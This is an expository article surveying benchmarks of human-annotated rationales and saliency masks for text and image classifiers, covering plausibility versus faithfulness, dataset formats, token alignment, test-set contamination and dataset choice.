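# Human-annotated rationale and saliency benchmarks for evaluating explanations of model predictions

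## What human explanation annotations are and what they are used to test

A human explanation annotation records which parts of an input a person marked as evidence for a label. The input and label might be a film review and "positive", a photograph and "boat", or a molecule and "toxic". Most datasets for training and testing classifiers contain only inputs and their correct labels, but some also include these annotations, which researchers use to evaluate explanations of model predictions. They run a method that scores how much each word or pixel mattered to a model's output, then measure how closely the scores match the human annotations.

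Nobody can tell why a neural network made a particular prediction by reading its millions of learned numbers, so researchers have built many techniques for estimating the reason. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) found in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* that these techniques can give varying and sometimes contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Comparing the explanations with human annotations is an obvious way to choose between the techniques.

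### The same idea in text, images and graphs

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of textual explanations, gives the example of a one-line film review, labelled negative, that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". A rationale is the part of a text that an annotator marks as evidence for its label, such as "extraordinarily horrendous" in this review. The annotation is exhaustive if it covers all the evidence, which here includes the phrase about wasting words. Both kinds of annotation produce a mask, which is a yes or no for every token (a word or piece of a word).

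A saliency map has the same shape but holds a score for every token. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a software library for comparing explanation methods, ran several methods on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The sentiment classifier put a probability of 0.92 on "positive". Three of the methods scored the tokens as follows, where a higher number means more support for "positive":

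| Token | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The sentence has no human annotation, but a reader who gets the joke would probably call the review negative and mark "nap". SHAP gives that word a score of zero, while LIME and the gradient method rank it first. However, the reader's mark would be evidence for "negative", while the scores concern "positive". Because an annotation explains a particular label, comparing it with an explanation of the model's prediction makes most sense when the model predicted that same label.

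For images, the annotator marks pixels. In VQA-X, a dataset of questions about photographs, annotators saw an image and an answer and outlined the objects or regions that best justified the answer, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025). A saliency map for an image holds one score per pixel, and researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the image.

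A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. If a compound causes mutations in DNA, a chemist might identify a nitro group, one nitrogen atom bound to two oxygen atoms, as the likely reason. The mask would then cover those three nodes and the two edges between them. An explanation method scores every node or edge in the molecule, and these scores are compared with the mask as they are for words.

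### How methods produce explanations

Gradient methods compute how much the model's output would change with a very small change in each input value. Other methods remove or hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of an image, or deletes one word, and records the fall in the model's confidence. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel was visible. SHAP, the first method in the table above, estimates how much each token adds to the output, averaged over many combinations of the other tokens.

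DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of text datasets with human rationales, caution that attention weights do not in general give faithful explanations. A network computes these weights while combining its tokens, and a large weight can be read as a sign of importance. The weights are probably unfaithful because the network has already blended each token with its neighbours before it applies them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues favour designs in which one network selects a rationale and a second network predicts from only the selected words, since its prediction cannot depend on words it never received. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), however, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want every design described as inherently interpretable to face the same tests as the rest.

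Researchers can also ask a language model which words it would mark. Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this with four open-weight models in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. For film reviews, they requested a rationale only after the model had classified the sentence correctly. On English review sentences, chance-corrected agreement with human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gradient-based explanations of the same models tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens, which few people would mark as evidence.

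### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whether that makes the gradient-based explanations worse depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people regard as the evidence, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers did not separate the two clearly and sometimes conflated them.

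Two classifiers can have similar accuracy but rely on different parts of an image. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that summarises small patches across the whole image, on recognising objects in a standard collection of photographs. Their average precision on boats was fairly close, at 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. Most of the network's score landed on the boat, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's score landed on the water underneath. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in this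 way for almost all samples in the dataset, and that it had learned to detect horses largely from a copyright watermark.

Bach and colleagues tested their heatmaps rather than relying on how they looked. They scrambled image regions with noise, starting with those the method scored highest, and the Fisher vector classifier's output fell more sharply than when they scrambled regions in random order.

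Suppose another method explained the Fisher vector classifier with a map that highlighted the boat. This map would score very well against a human outline of the boat but would be wrong about the classifier, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The map that highlighted the water is faithful because it is right about the classifier, but it would score badly against the same outline because it is implausible to a human.

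Someone who sees only the map cannot tell which situation they are in. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, describes four possible cases. A map that highlights the boat may be a correct account of a good classifier or a false account of a water detector, and the reverse is true of a map that highlights the water. Comparing the map with a human outline of the boat shows whether the map highlights the boat or the water, but not whether it is a correct account of the model. According to the review, judging a map by its plausibility leads to the right conclusion in only one of the four cases, the one where the model and the explanation method are both sound.

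Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can cause harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They argue that asking more people, or better qualified ones, whether an explanation is faithful does not solve the problem, because anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation.

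Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the input, as Bach and colleagues did. Attanasio and colleagues tested the film sentence with the comprehensiveness score, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed. Removing the tokens that SHAP ranked highest cut the probability of "positive" by 0.41, averaged over several cut-offs, compared with 0.01 for LIME. LIME had ranked "nap" first, as a human reader might, but the tokens it ranked highest had almost no effect on the prediction. SHAP gave the joke little weight because the joke apparently had little effect on the classifier. Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the word "great" pushes the model towards "positive" whatever the context.

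These tests also have limitations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on particular assumptions, that conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and that validating the measures remains an open problem. Plausibility is also valuable in its own right. Atanasova and colleagues, who measure agreement with human rationales alongside faithfulness, assume that users more easily understand explanations that are close to human reasoning. This assumption is reasonable as long as people don't mistake ease of understanding for accuracy.

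### Where the reference evidence comes from

So far the reference has been something a person marked to explain a label. Many evaluations use a different kind of reference, which affects what a score can mean.

Even when people are asked to explain a label, the instructions vary. Most datasets of rationales give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators first chose a label themselves and then marked the words that supported it. For one set of commonsense questions, they were told to mark any word whose removal would lower their confidence in the answer they had chosen. This is close to a comprehensiveness test applied to the annotator's own judgment, and it records why annotators gave their answer, which may differ from the dataset's correct label.

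A proxy annotation is a marking made for another purpose that researchers reuse as an explanation. In images, the usual examples are object outlines and bounding boxes. An outline of a boat shows where the boat is, but the person who drew it wasn't asked what made it recognisable as a boat. If the boat is a small smudge on the horizon, the answer might well include the water around it. For text, Wiegreffe and Marasović mention the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for which crowdworkers rated the sentiment of separate phrases from film reviews. Other researchers later merged the phrases whose sentiment matched that of the whole review and treated them as rationales.

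Bounding boxes can also be used to study the model rather than to score its explanations. Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance their method assigned to pixels outside the box by the average inside it, and read a high ratio as a sign that the classifier was using context. They had first checked the method by scrambling image regions, so they could treat a mismatch with the box as a finding about the model. An evaluation that scores explanations by their overlap with the box would count the same mismatch as a fault in the explanation method.

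With planted evidence, the makers of a dataset build the label from some part of the input, so they know which part determines it without anyone having to judge the particular input. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) presents an image dataset of this sort, with questions about computer-generated scenes. Each question corresponds to a small program that computes the answer from a description of the scene. The program's steps also identify the objects that the answer depends on, and these objects determine the masks. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a graph dataset called ShapeGGen, where the label depends on whether the graph contains certain motifs, such as a house-shaped group of nodes.

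Dembinsky and colleagues list 119 publications that compare explanations with a reference in the dataset, of which 69 use human annotations (a category that includes proxies) and 50 use synthetic data. They hold that human annotations measure plausibility, and that synthetic data can measure faithfulness if the label has only one possible basis. That condition is not always met in practice. Using synthetic data this way also assumes that a model with accurate predictions relied on the planted evidence. The assumption fails if the model used an unintended shortcut, as the Fisher vector classifier did when it relied on the water.

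### From training signal to test

Wiegreffe and Marasović identify three uses for human annotations: giving a classifier an extra training signal to make it more accurate, providing examples from which a model learns to produce explanations, and evaluating explanations. Evaluation was not the first of these uses.

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted the extra training signal. Labelled data was expensive, and they reasoned that an annotator who had already read a review to classify it could highlight the reasons with little further effort. One of them marked rationales in 1,800 film reviews, between eight and nine per review on average. For each training review *x* they made contrast copies *v*, each with one marked phrase deleted. Their classifier was linear, which means that it learned a list of word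 weights *w* and scored a review by the weighted sum *w·x*. For positive reviews they added the requirement

*w·x* − *w·v* ≥ *μ*,

with the signs reversed for negative ones, and allowed violations at a cost. In words, the classifier should be less sure of its verdict, by a margin *μ*, once a phrase that a person found important has gone. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With only 800 reviews and their rationales it reached 89.3%, better than 1,600 reviews achieved without them.

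Later work also used human rationales to teach models to explain their predictions. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) reports that human judges preferred the explanations of a text classifier whose attention was trained on human rationales to those of an ordinary attention model. These judgments measure plausibility, so they don't show whether the explanations also became more faithful.

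Zaidan and colleagues collected the film review rationales to train classifiers, and they told their annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." This suited training because a classifier can learn from a few good phrases. When the rationales are used to test explanations, however, a method loses marks for finding real evidence that the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had to collect exhaustive annotations for part of the film data when they included it in ERASER.

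Zaidan and colleagues also found that classifiers trained only on the marked phrases did worse than classifiers trained on the rest of the review text. Evidently, much of what a model can use to tell positive reviews from negative ones is in words that no annotator highlighted. A faithful explanation of a model that uses those words would have to point to them.

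## Choosing a text benchmark: marked words, sentences and paragraphs

Annotators marked phrases in Zaidan and colleagues' film review dataset, and single words, whole sentences or whole paragraphs in other text datasets. The unit they marked largely determines which explanations a dataset can test.

Free spans are stretches of text of any length that annotators choose. They suit tasks in which a few words can determine the label, such as sentiment classification or hate speech detection. Whole sentences suit fact checking and reading comprehension. If a claim gives 1994 as the year a film came out, the evidence is a sentence that dates the film, because "1994" alone would not support the claim. Paragraphs suit long documents such as court judgments, where one relevant fact can take several sentences to set out.

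A method that scores single tokens is poorly suited to sentence annotations. It may give high scores to "1994" and the film's title but almost nothing to the rest of the sentence, and so appear to miss most of the evidence. The evaluator can correct for this by averaging the token scores within each sentence and checking whether the marked sentences score highest. Adding the scores instead would favour long sentences. No similar correction exists for a method that selects whole sentences when the annotators marked single words. DeYoung and colleagues considered one such method inappropriate for datasets with very short rationales and reported no results for it on those datasets.

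### ERASER's seven datasets

ERASER is a convenient place to start because it offers seven English datasets in one format. DeYoung and colleagues converted all seven from earlier work and added some annotations of their own. The dataset sizes and shares of marked text below are theirs, and the shares are for the training sets. Most of the information on who marked the text comes from Wiegreffe and Marasović's survey.

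| Dataset | Task | Examples | Tokens per text | Share marked | Unit marked | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome, according to a trial report? | 9,889 | 4,761 | 1.3% | Spans of about 39 tokens | Medical experts |
| BoolQ | Yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | about 10,700 | 3,583 | 6.6% | One passage of about 110 tokens | Passage comes from the original dataset; crowdworkers re-marked 199 test articles |
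| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% | Phrases of about 8 tokens | One of the dataset's makers |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 110,190 | 327 | 20.0% | Sentences | Crowdworkers |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 32,091 | 303 | 17.4% | Sentences | Crowdworkers |
| CoS-E | Commonsense question with five possible answers | 10,917 | 28 | 26.6% | Spans of about 7 tokens | Crowdworkers |
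| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 568,939 | 16 | 27.3% | Words, about 2 at a time | Crowdworkers |

The same raw score is more impressive on a dataset where less of the text is marked. A token picked at random would be a marked one about one time in four on e-SNLI, but only one time in 75 on Evidence Inference.

Length matters mainly because longer texts take more computation. DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT, then a standard language model, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ because the texts were too long, so they used an older kind of word representation instead. Many newer models accept texts of this length, but methods such as LIME still have to run the model on many altered copies of each text. A thousand copies of an average Evidence Inference article come to nearly five million tokens, compared with 16,000 for a thousand copies of an average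 e-SNLI text.

Some datasets also have annotation rules that limit which explanations can match the annotation. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if it entailed the second, and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. For neutral pairs, where neither relation holds, they could mark words only in the second sentence. Any explanation that points to the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore disagrees with the annotation, whatever the model relied on. This rule is odd because a reader needs both sentences to tell that a pair is neutral. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate an insufficient rationale with a neutral pair in which the first sentence describes a man in white shorts and the second says he is running on the sidewalk.

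For ERASER's version of FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues removed every claim labeled "not enough info" and claims with support in more than one document, so scores on it are not comparable with scores on the original. ERASER's overview lists 911,938 training items for e-SNLI, but that figure counts separate sentences, and there are 549,309 training pairs.

### How datasets store the markings

The position of a marked phrase can take three forms in a data file. Suppose an annotator marks "extraordinarily horrendous" in the review that begins "this film is extraordinarily horrendous". Counting from zero, and giving as the end the first position after the phrase, the forms are:

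| Form | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Character offsets | 13 to 39 |
| Token offsets | 3 to 5 |
| Mask over the first five words | 0 0 0 1 1 |

Software differs on whether the end position is part of the phrase. AllenNLP, a library for building language models, returns inclusive token positions, which would be 3 to 4 here. Mixing the two conventions adds or drops a word at the end of every rationale.

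Each ERASER record contains a query, a label and one or more groups of evidence. A group holds passages that belong together, such as two sentences a reader must combine to answer a question. Each piece of evidence includes its text, the name of its document and its position in that document.

MultiRC's rationales belong to the questions, so the same sentences serve as evidence for every candidate answer, right or wrong. In one record shown on Hugging Face, the query combines a question about the objects in or on Allan's desk with the candidate answer "Eraser". The label is "False", and the evidence includes the sentence in which Allan takes out some paper and an inkpot. An evaluation on MultiRC can therefore show whether an explanation identifies the relevant part of the passage, but not whether it distinguishes the reasons for accepting one answer from the reasons for rejecting another.

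Ready-made loading scripts may discard part of a record. On Hugging Face, the script for *eraser multi rc* reads only the first group of evidence, while the script for *movie rationales* merges all the groups into a single list. Both keep the text of the evidence but drop its position. If an annotator marked "great" in a review that contains the word twice, the user can't tell which occurrence the annotator meant. Reading the original files is safer.

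HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, stores rationales as masks. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain*, each record has a list of the post's words and, for each annotator's rationale, a list of zeros and ones of the same length. This preserves disagreements, but users must decide how to combine the lists. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) keep a token if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale marked it. This means two votes when there are three rationales but only one when there are two, in which case the "majority" mask contains everything that either person marked.

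*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares majority masks with the union, which includes every token that any annotator marked, and with a graded version that gives each token a degree of importance. The union often marks more tokens than the majority mask and never fewer, so a paper that reports agreement with HateXplain should name the version it used.

### When a model's tokens differ from the annotators' words

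Annotators mark words, but language models often split rare words into smaller tokens, so "horrendous" might become "hor", "rend" and "ous". DeYoung and colleagues split ERASER's texts into tokens with the general-purpose program spaCy, whose tokens will not match those of most language models. The evaluator has to align the two sets of tokens before computing any score.

Marked character spans can be converted into marked tokens by matching their positions in the text. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text for a model, can report where each token begins and ends in the original string, and Eilertsen and colleagues use these positions for the conversion. AllenNLP has a function that finds the closest matching tokens and sets an error flag if the boundaries don't coincide. The flag can mean that the tokenizer split the text in an unexpected place or that the annotated span is itself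 wrong, for instance because it begins in the middle of a word. It's worth counting these errors and reading a few before going further.

The evaluator must also choose whether to score tokens or words. Suppose the annotator marked "extraordinarily horrendous", the tokenizer keeps the first word whole but splits the second into three tokens, and the explanation highlights only "extraordinarily". Recall is then a half if the evaluator scores words, but a quarter if they score tokens. Scoring words is usually better, because the result doesn't depend on the tokenizer and the evaluator can compare different models. The evaluator must then combine the scores of each word's tokens. Adding them up favours words that the tokenizer split, so the average or the maximum is safer.

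Long texts cause a different problem, because the marked evidence may lie beyond the model's input limit. Eilertsen and colleagues cut their inputs and masks at 128 tokens for English posts and 512 for Portuguese comments, which may do little harm with short texts. But an average Evidence Inference article has more than nine times as many tokens as a 512-token model can take. If the marked passage comes after the cut, no explanation of that model's prediction can include it. Cutting the mask too hides the problem, since the example then has no marked evidence. The evaluator should report how many examples lose their evidence this way, and either leave them out or use a model that can take the whole text.

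The text may also have changed since the annotators saw it. The BoolQ team did not keep the Wikipedia articles its passages came from. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the closest match to each passage and dropped the question if the similarity was below 90 on a 100-point scale. They also repaired faulty characters in FEVER, so positions from the original release may be slightly off in ERASER's version.

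Informal and non-English text makes alignment even harder. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses BullySent, a collection of 6,436 posts that mix Hindi and English. It reports that inconsistent spelling and Hindi words written in Latin letters complicate the comparison with human rationales. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) matches words in English but single characters in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Character scores are not comparable with word scores, for the same reason that token and word scores differ.

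That paper's masks for e-SNLI can also contain words that no annotator marked, because it makes them by matching words in the annotators' written explanations to the input. This method may mark input words that aren't evidence and miss evidence that an annotator paraphrased. e-SNLI also includes words that annotators highlighted directly, which are a better reference for a saliency map.

### English datasets outside ERASER

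HateXplain is the best-known English dataset of marked words for hate speech. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, they also marked the words or phrases behind the decision. Normal posts have no rationales, so HateXplain cannot test an explanation of why a model considered a post harmless.

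HateXplain excluded posts with links, pictures or videos because the annotators might not have had the information these contained. This helps when evaluating explanations, since the model and the annotators had the same text. HateXplain also used a list of offensive terms from earlier work to collect posts, so many posts probably contain a well-known slur, and a method that highlights little besides slurs might agree with the annotators quite well. The dataset card gives the licence as CC BY 4.0 in one place and MIT in another, so it is worth checking before redistributing the data.

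For fact checking, the survey by Wiegreffe and Marasović lists SciFact, in which experts marked evidence of one to three sentences for 995 scientific claims. It is much smaller than FEVER but better suited to testing explanations of technical text. HotpotQA has 112,779 questions with marked sentences. Answering one usually means combining facts from more than one article, so the dataset is useful for testing whether an explanation method finds all the necessary facts.

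The coarsest annotations in the survey mark paragraphs. One example is a set of about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), where the task is to predict which violations the applicant alleged. Some of its rationales come from automatic extraction and others from an expert. An evaluator should report results on the two separately, because only the expert rationales can be used to measure agreement with a person.

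A text can also have several correct labels, each with its own evidence. INAS, a dataset used in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), has the titles and abstracts of 954 papers on invasive species. The labels record which of ten common hypotheses a paper addresses, and 750 of the papers have marked spans. Some papers address more than one hypothesis, so the explanation method has to produce a separate saliency map for each label.

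### Languages other than English

In 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović surveyed 65 datasets and found that only one, SCAT, was not entirely in English. SCAT contains about 14,000 examples for machine translation. More datasets covering other languages have appeared since then, mostly for hate speech. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual hate speech benchmark, lists datasets with human rationales for Vietnamese, Persian, Brazilian Portuguese, and mixtures of English with Tamil or Kannada.

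HateBRXplain (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) contains 7,000 comments in Brazilian Portuguese, of which the 3,500 offensive ones have rationales from two annotators. According to Muscato and colleagues, the comments come from Instagram and concern Brazilian politicians, and the annotators were experts who agreed more closely than HateXplain's crowdworkers. Muscato and colleagues used HateBRXplain and HateXplain partly because few other datasets have token-level rationales for subjective tasks. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) has since introduced HateBRMoralXplain, also in Brazilian Portuguese, in which experts marked the words that express a moral judgment. Marking these words is a narrower task than marking what makes a comment offensive, so a good explanation of a hate speech classifier might reasonably differ from these rationales.

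*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) has word-level rationales for 6,004 Hindi posts and 4,492 Telugu posts, along with 6,334 in English. Three annotators marked each post. The Hindi posts average about 19 words and the Telugu posts between six and seven, but the average rationale is about three words in both languages. Annotators therefore marked a much larger share of the Telugu text, so a method that picks words at random will score higher on it.

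The Telugu comments were originally written in Latin letters, and Rehman and colleagues used a program to convert them to Telugu script, so the rationales cannot be used directly with a model that reads the original comments.

Translating an English dataset is cheaper than collecting a new one. *Lost in Interpretation* does this with HateXplain, transferring each marked span to the words in the corresponding positions of the translation. Even if this alignment is perfect, the spans still reflect what English-speaking annotators noticed in English posts. A Hindi example from Rehman and colleagues suggests how much such a dataset can miss. The post says, roughly, that whoever feels offended may comment and that dogs are allowed to bark. The human rationale includes the word for dogs and the expressions for taking offence and barking. Three language models picked out the word for dogs but missed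 the other two expressions. Rehman and colleagues attribute this to neglect of the cultural side of the language.

Some new "explainable" datasets don't have marked text. *BanHADEX* (Raquib, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) has 19,203 YouTube comments in Bangla, each with a concise explanation. It may be a good choice for evaluating written reasons, but someone who wants to score a saliency map should first check whether the explanations identify particular words.

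### Reused, faulty and withdrawn data

Some of the rationales in Wiegreffe and Marasović's survey are proxy annotations, meaning they were collected for a purpose other than explanation. In MultiRC, annotators marked sentences to check that each question required more than one sentence to answer. A reader needs the marked sentences to answer the question, so they work fairly well as explanations. The merged phrases of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) are weaker evidence, because nobody chose them to explain the label of a whole review.

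Researchers still reuse annotations in this way. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) includes the merged SST phrases and adds two newly repurposed datasets, one that marks grammatical chunks and one that marks names. It also uses AURC-8, whose annotators marked the parts of sentences that make an argument. These parts become the rationales for a new task, deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. This is easier to defend than reusing the SST phrases, because a sentence contains an argument exactly when some part of it makes one.

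CoS-E has different problems. DeYoung and colleagues had to delete questions whose rationales were missing or could not be automatically located in the text. This seems to have affected few questions, since the survey lists 10,962 examples in v1.11, the larger version, and ERASER kept 10,917. But these deletions would not remove a careless rationale that quotes the question correctly. Evaluators who use CoS-E should read a sample of the annotations and say which version they used, because the earlier v1.0 has only 8,560 examples.

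BeerAdvocate, a collection of beer reviews common in older papers on rationales, is no longer a sound choice. Wiegreffe and Marasović left it out of their survey because it had been retracted. They also found that only about two thirds of the papers they covered reported a licence, either in the paper or in its repository, so an evaluator may have to ask a dataset's makers for permission before publishing a modified copy.

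### Public test sets and language models

ERASER's test sets are public, so a language model trained on large amounts of internet text may have seen the test examples, including the rationales. The BoolQ and MultiRC test examples were public even earlier, because DeYoung and colleagues took them from the validation sets of the original datasets. They released ERASER's test sets partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled, and they planned to collect further annotations and keep those hidden.

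If a model saw the benchmark in training, the effect on the evaluation depends on how the evaluator obtains the explanation. A language model asked to list the words that support its prediction could reproduce the human rationale from memory, and so score well for plausibility even if it couldn't find the evidence in a new text. A gradient map of the same model can't reproduce a memorized annotation in this way. But it could still be a poor guide to how the model usually works, because a model that has memorized the correct label might rely on different words in a familiar text than in an unfamiliar one.

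There seems to be no direct evidence that any particular language model has memorised these rationales, but the files are public, so a model could have. An evaluator can look for signs of this by giving the model the first part of a test record and checking whether it completes the list of evidence word for word. The evaluator can also have people annotate a few dozen recent texts under the original instructions, then compare how well the model agrees with the annotators on old and new texts. A large drop on the new texts would suggest memorisation, although they might also be harder.

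Restricting access can reduce the risk. Salles and colleagues require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading HateBRXplain from Hugging Face, which should keep out web crawlers. This doesn't help if someone else posts an open copy.

### Which dataset to use

An evaluator with no particular task in mind could begin with Movie Reviews. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* recommends it for measuring agreement with people because the task is simple. If a model's rationale differs from the human one, the model probably still understood the review. The test set also has exhaustive annotations, but it contains only 200 reviews, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. A larger dataset such as e-SNLI makes a useful second test.

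For a particular application, the task and language should come first, followed by the form of the explanation.

| Task | Explanation to test | Dataset | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of long reviews | Token scores or phrases | Movie Reviews | Use the exhaustive annotations for testing |
| Relation between two sentences | Token scores | e-SNLI | The label restricts where annotators could mark |
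| Commonsense questions | Token scores or phrases | CoS-E v1.11 | Read a sample of the rationales first |
| Hate speech in English | Token scores | HateXplain | Normal posts have no rationales |
| Hate speech in Portuguese | Token scores | HateBRXplain | Two annotators, so a half-vote rule gives the union |
| Hate speech in Hindi or Telugu | Token scores | X-MuTeST | A program converted the Telugu script |
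| Scientific abstracts with several labels | A separate set of token scores for each label | INAS | Only 750 papers have marked spans |
| Fact checking | Selected sentences | FEVER, or SciFact for science | ERASER's FEVER has no "not enough info" claims |
| Reading comprehension | Selected sentences | MultiRC or HotpotQA | In MultiRC, all answers to a question share a rationale |
| Yes/no questions about long articles | Selected passage | BoolQ | The passages come from approximate matching |
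| Results of medical trials | Selected spans | Evidence Inference | Many models will cut off the evidence |
| Court cases | Selected paragraphs | ECtHR | Separate the expert's annotations from the automatic ones |
| Hate speech in Bangla | Written reasons | BanHADEX | Check the format before using it for saliency maps |

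## Choosing an image benchmark: pixel masks, boxes and attention maps

People can mark the evidence in an image in more ways than they can in a text. They can outline it, draw a box around it, click on it, uncover it in a blurred picture, or look at it while a camera tracks their eyes. These formats record different things, so a saliency map that matches one may not match another.

| Format | What the person does | What the marking records |
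|---|---|---|
| Drawn mask | Outlines or paints the evidence | Whether each pixel is evidence, yes or no |
| Bounding box | Drags a rectangle around an object | Roughly where the object is, with some background in the corners |
| Averaged mask | Draws a mask, as several others do for the same image | The share of people who marked each pixel |
| Unblurring map | Sharpens parts of a blurred image to answer a question | How much the person sharpened each region |
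| Click map | Clicks or paints over the parts that identify an object | How often players chose each region |
| Gaze map | Looks at the image during a task | Where the eyes rested |

If nine of ten people mark a cat's face but only two mark its tail, an averaged mask gives the face a value of 0.9 and the tail 0.2. A single drawn mask either includes the tail or leaves it out.

### The eight datasets in Saliency-Bench

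*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) offers eight image datasets in a common format, much as ERASER does for text. The details below mostly come from the March 2025 revision. It classes the markings in the first five datasets as human annotation and those in the last three as foreground extraction (separating an object from its background).

| Dataset | Task | Images | Images with markings | Source of the markings |
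|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | Man or woman? | 5,000 | 3,454 | Five annotators drew the evidence |
| Environment-XAI | Natural or urban scene? | 5,000 | 3,052 | Five annotators drew the evidence |
| Disease-XAI | Nodule in a lung scan? | 5,250 | 2,625 | Up to four radiologists marked the nodules |
| Cancer-XAI | Tumour in a pancreas scan? | 361 | 281 | A medical student marked the tumours and a radiologist corrected them |
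| Security-XAI | Prohibited item in a baggage X-ray? | 17,654 | 8,827 | Boxes around the items |
| Pet-XAI | Which of 37 breeds? | 7,390 | 7,349 | Outlines of the whole animal |
| Action-XAI | Which of 127 activities? | 11,511 | Probably 1,185 | Evidence drawn by hand for an earlier dataset, ACT-X |
| Object-XAI | Which of 20 kinds of object? | 4,318 | 4,318 | Outlines of the whole object |

The benchmark's project page, *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), uses the term "human explanation annotations" too broadly by applying it to all eight datasets. For Gender-XAI and Environment-XAI, annotators highlighted the areas they believed contributed to the classification. Most of the other markings are proxy annotations. The radiologists, for example, were locating nodules rather than explaining a label.

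In Pet-XAI, the outline of the animal is a weak proxy for a human explanation because the dataset's labels are breeds. Zhang and colleagues argue that the outline resembles what a person would mark when asked why a picture shows a cat or a dog, which is reasonable for telling cats from dogs. But someone asked why a cat is a Siamese would probably point to its blue eyes and its dark face, ears, paws and tail, while the outline covers the whole cat, whatever its breed.

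Suppose a Siamese cat takes up 10,000 pixels of a photo and the parts that identify its breed take up 2,500. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. A map that highlights exactly the identifying parts has an IoU of 0.25 with the cat's outline, while a map that highlights the whole cat scores 1, even though it doesn't show what distinguishes a Siamese from other breeds. The outline is good enough only for a cruder check, such as whether a map highlights the cat or the sofa behind it.

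Outlines work better as rationales when the label indicates only that something is present. In Disease-XAI, the nodule is the reason for the label "nodule", so a radiologist asked to mark the evidence would probably choose much the same pixels as the outline.

A marking around a gun identifies good evidence for the label "prohibited item", but the boxes in Security-XAI are a crude way to mark it. A thin knife lying diagonally might fill a tenth of its box, so a map that highlights exactly the knife would have an IoU of only 0.1. The objects in a baggage X-ray also overlap and are partly transparent, so a single pixel can show both the knife and a shoe on top of it.

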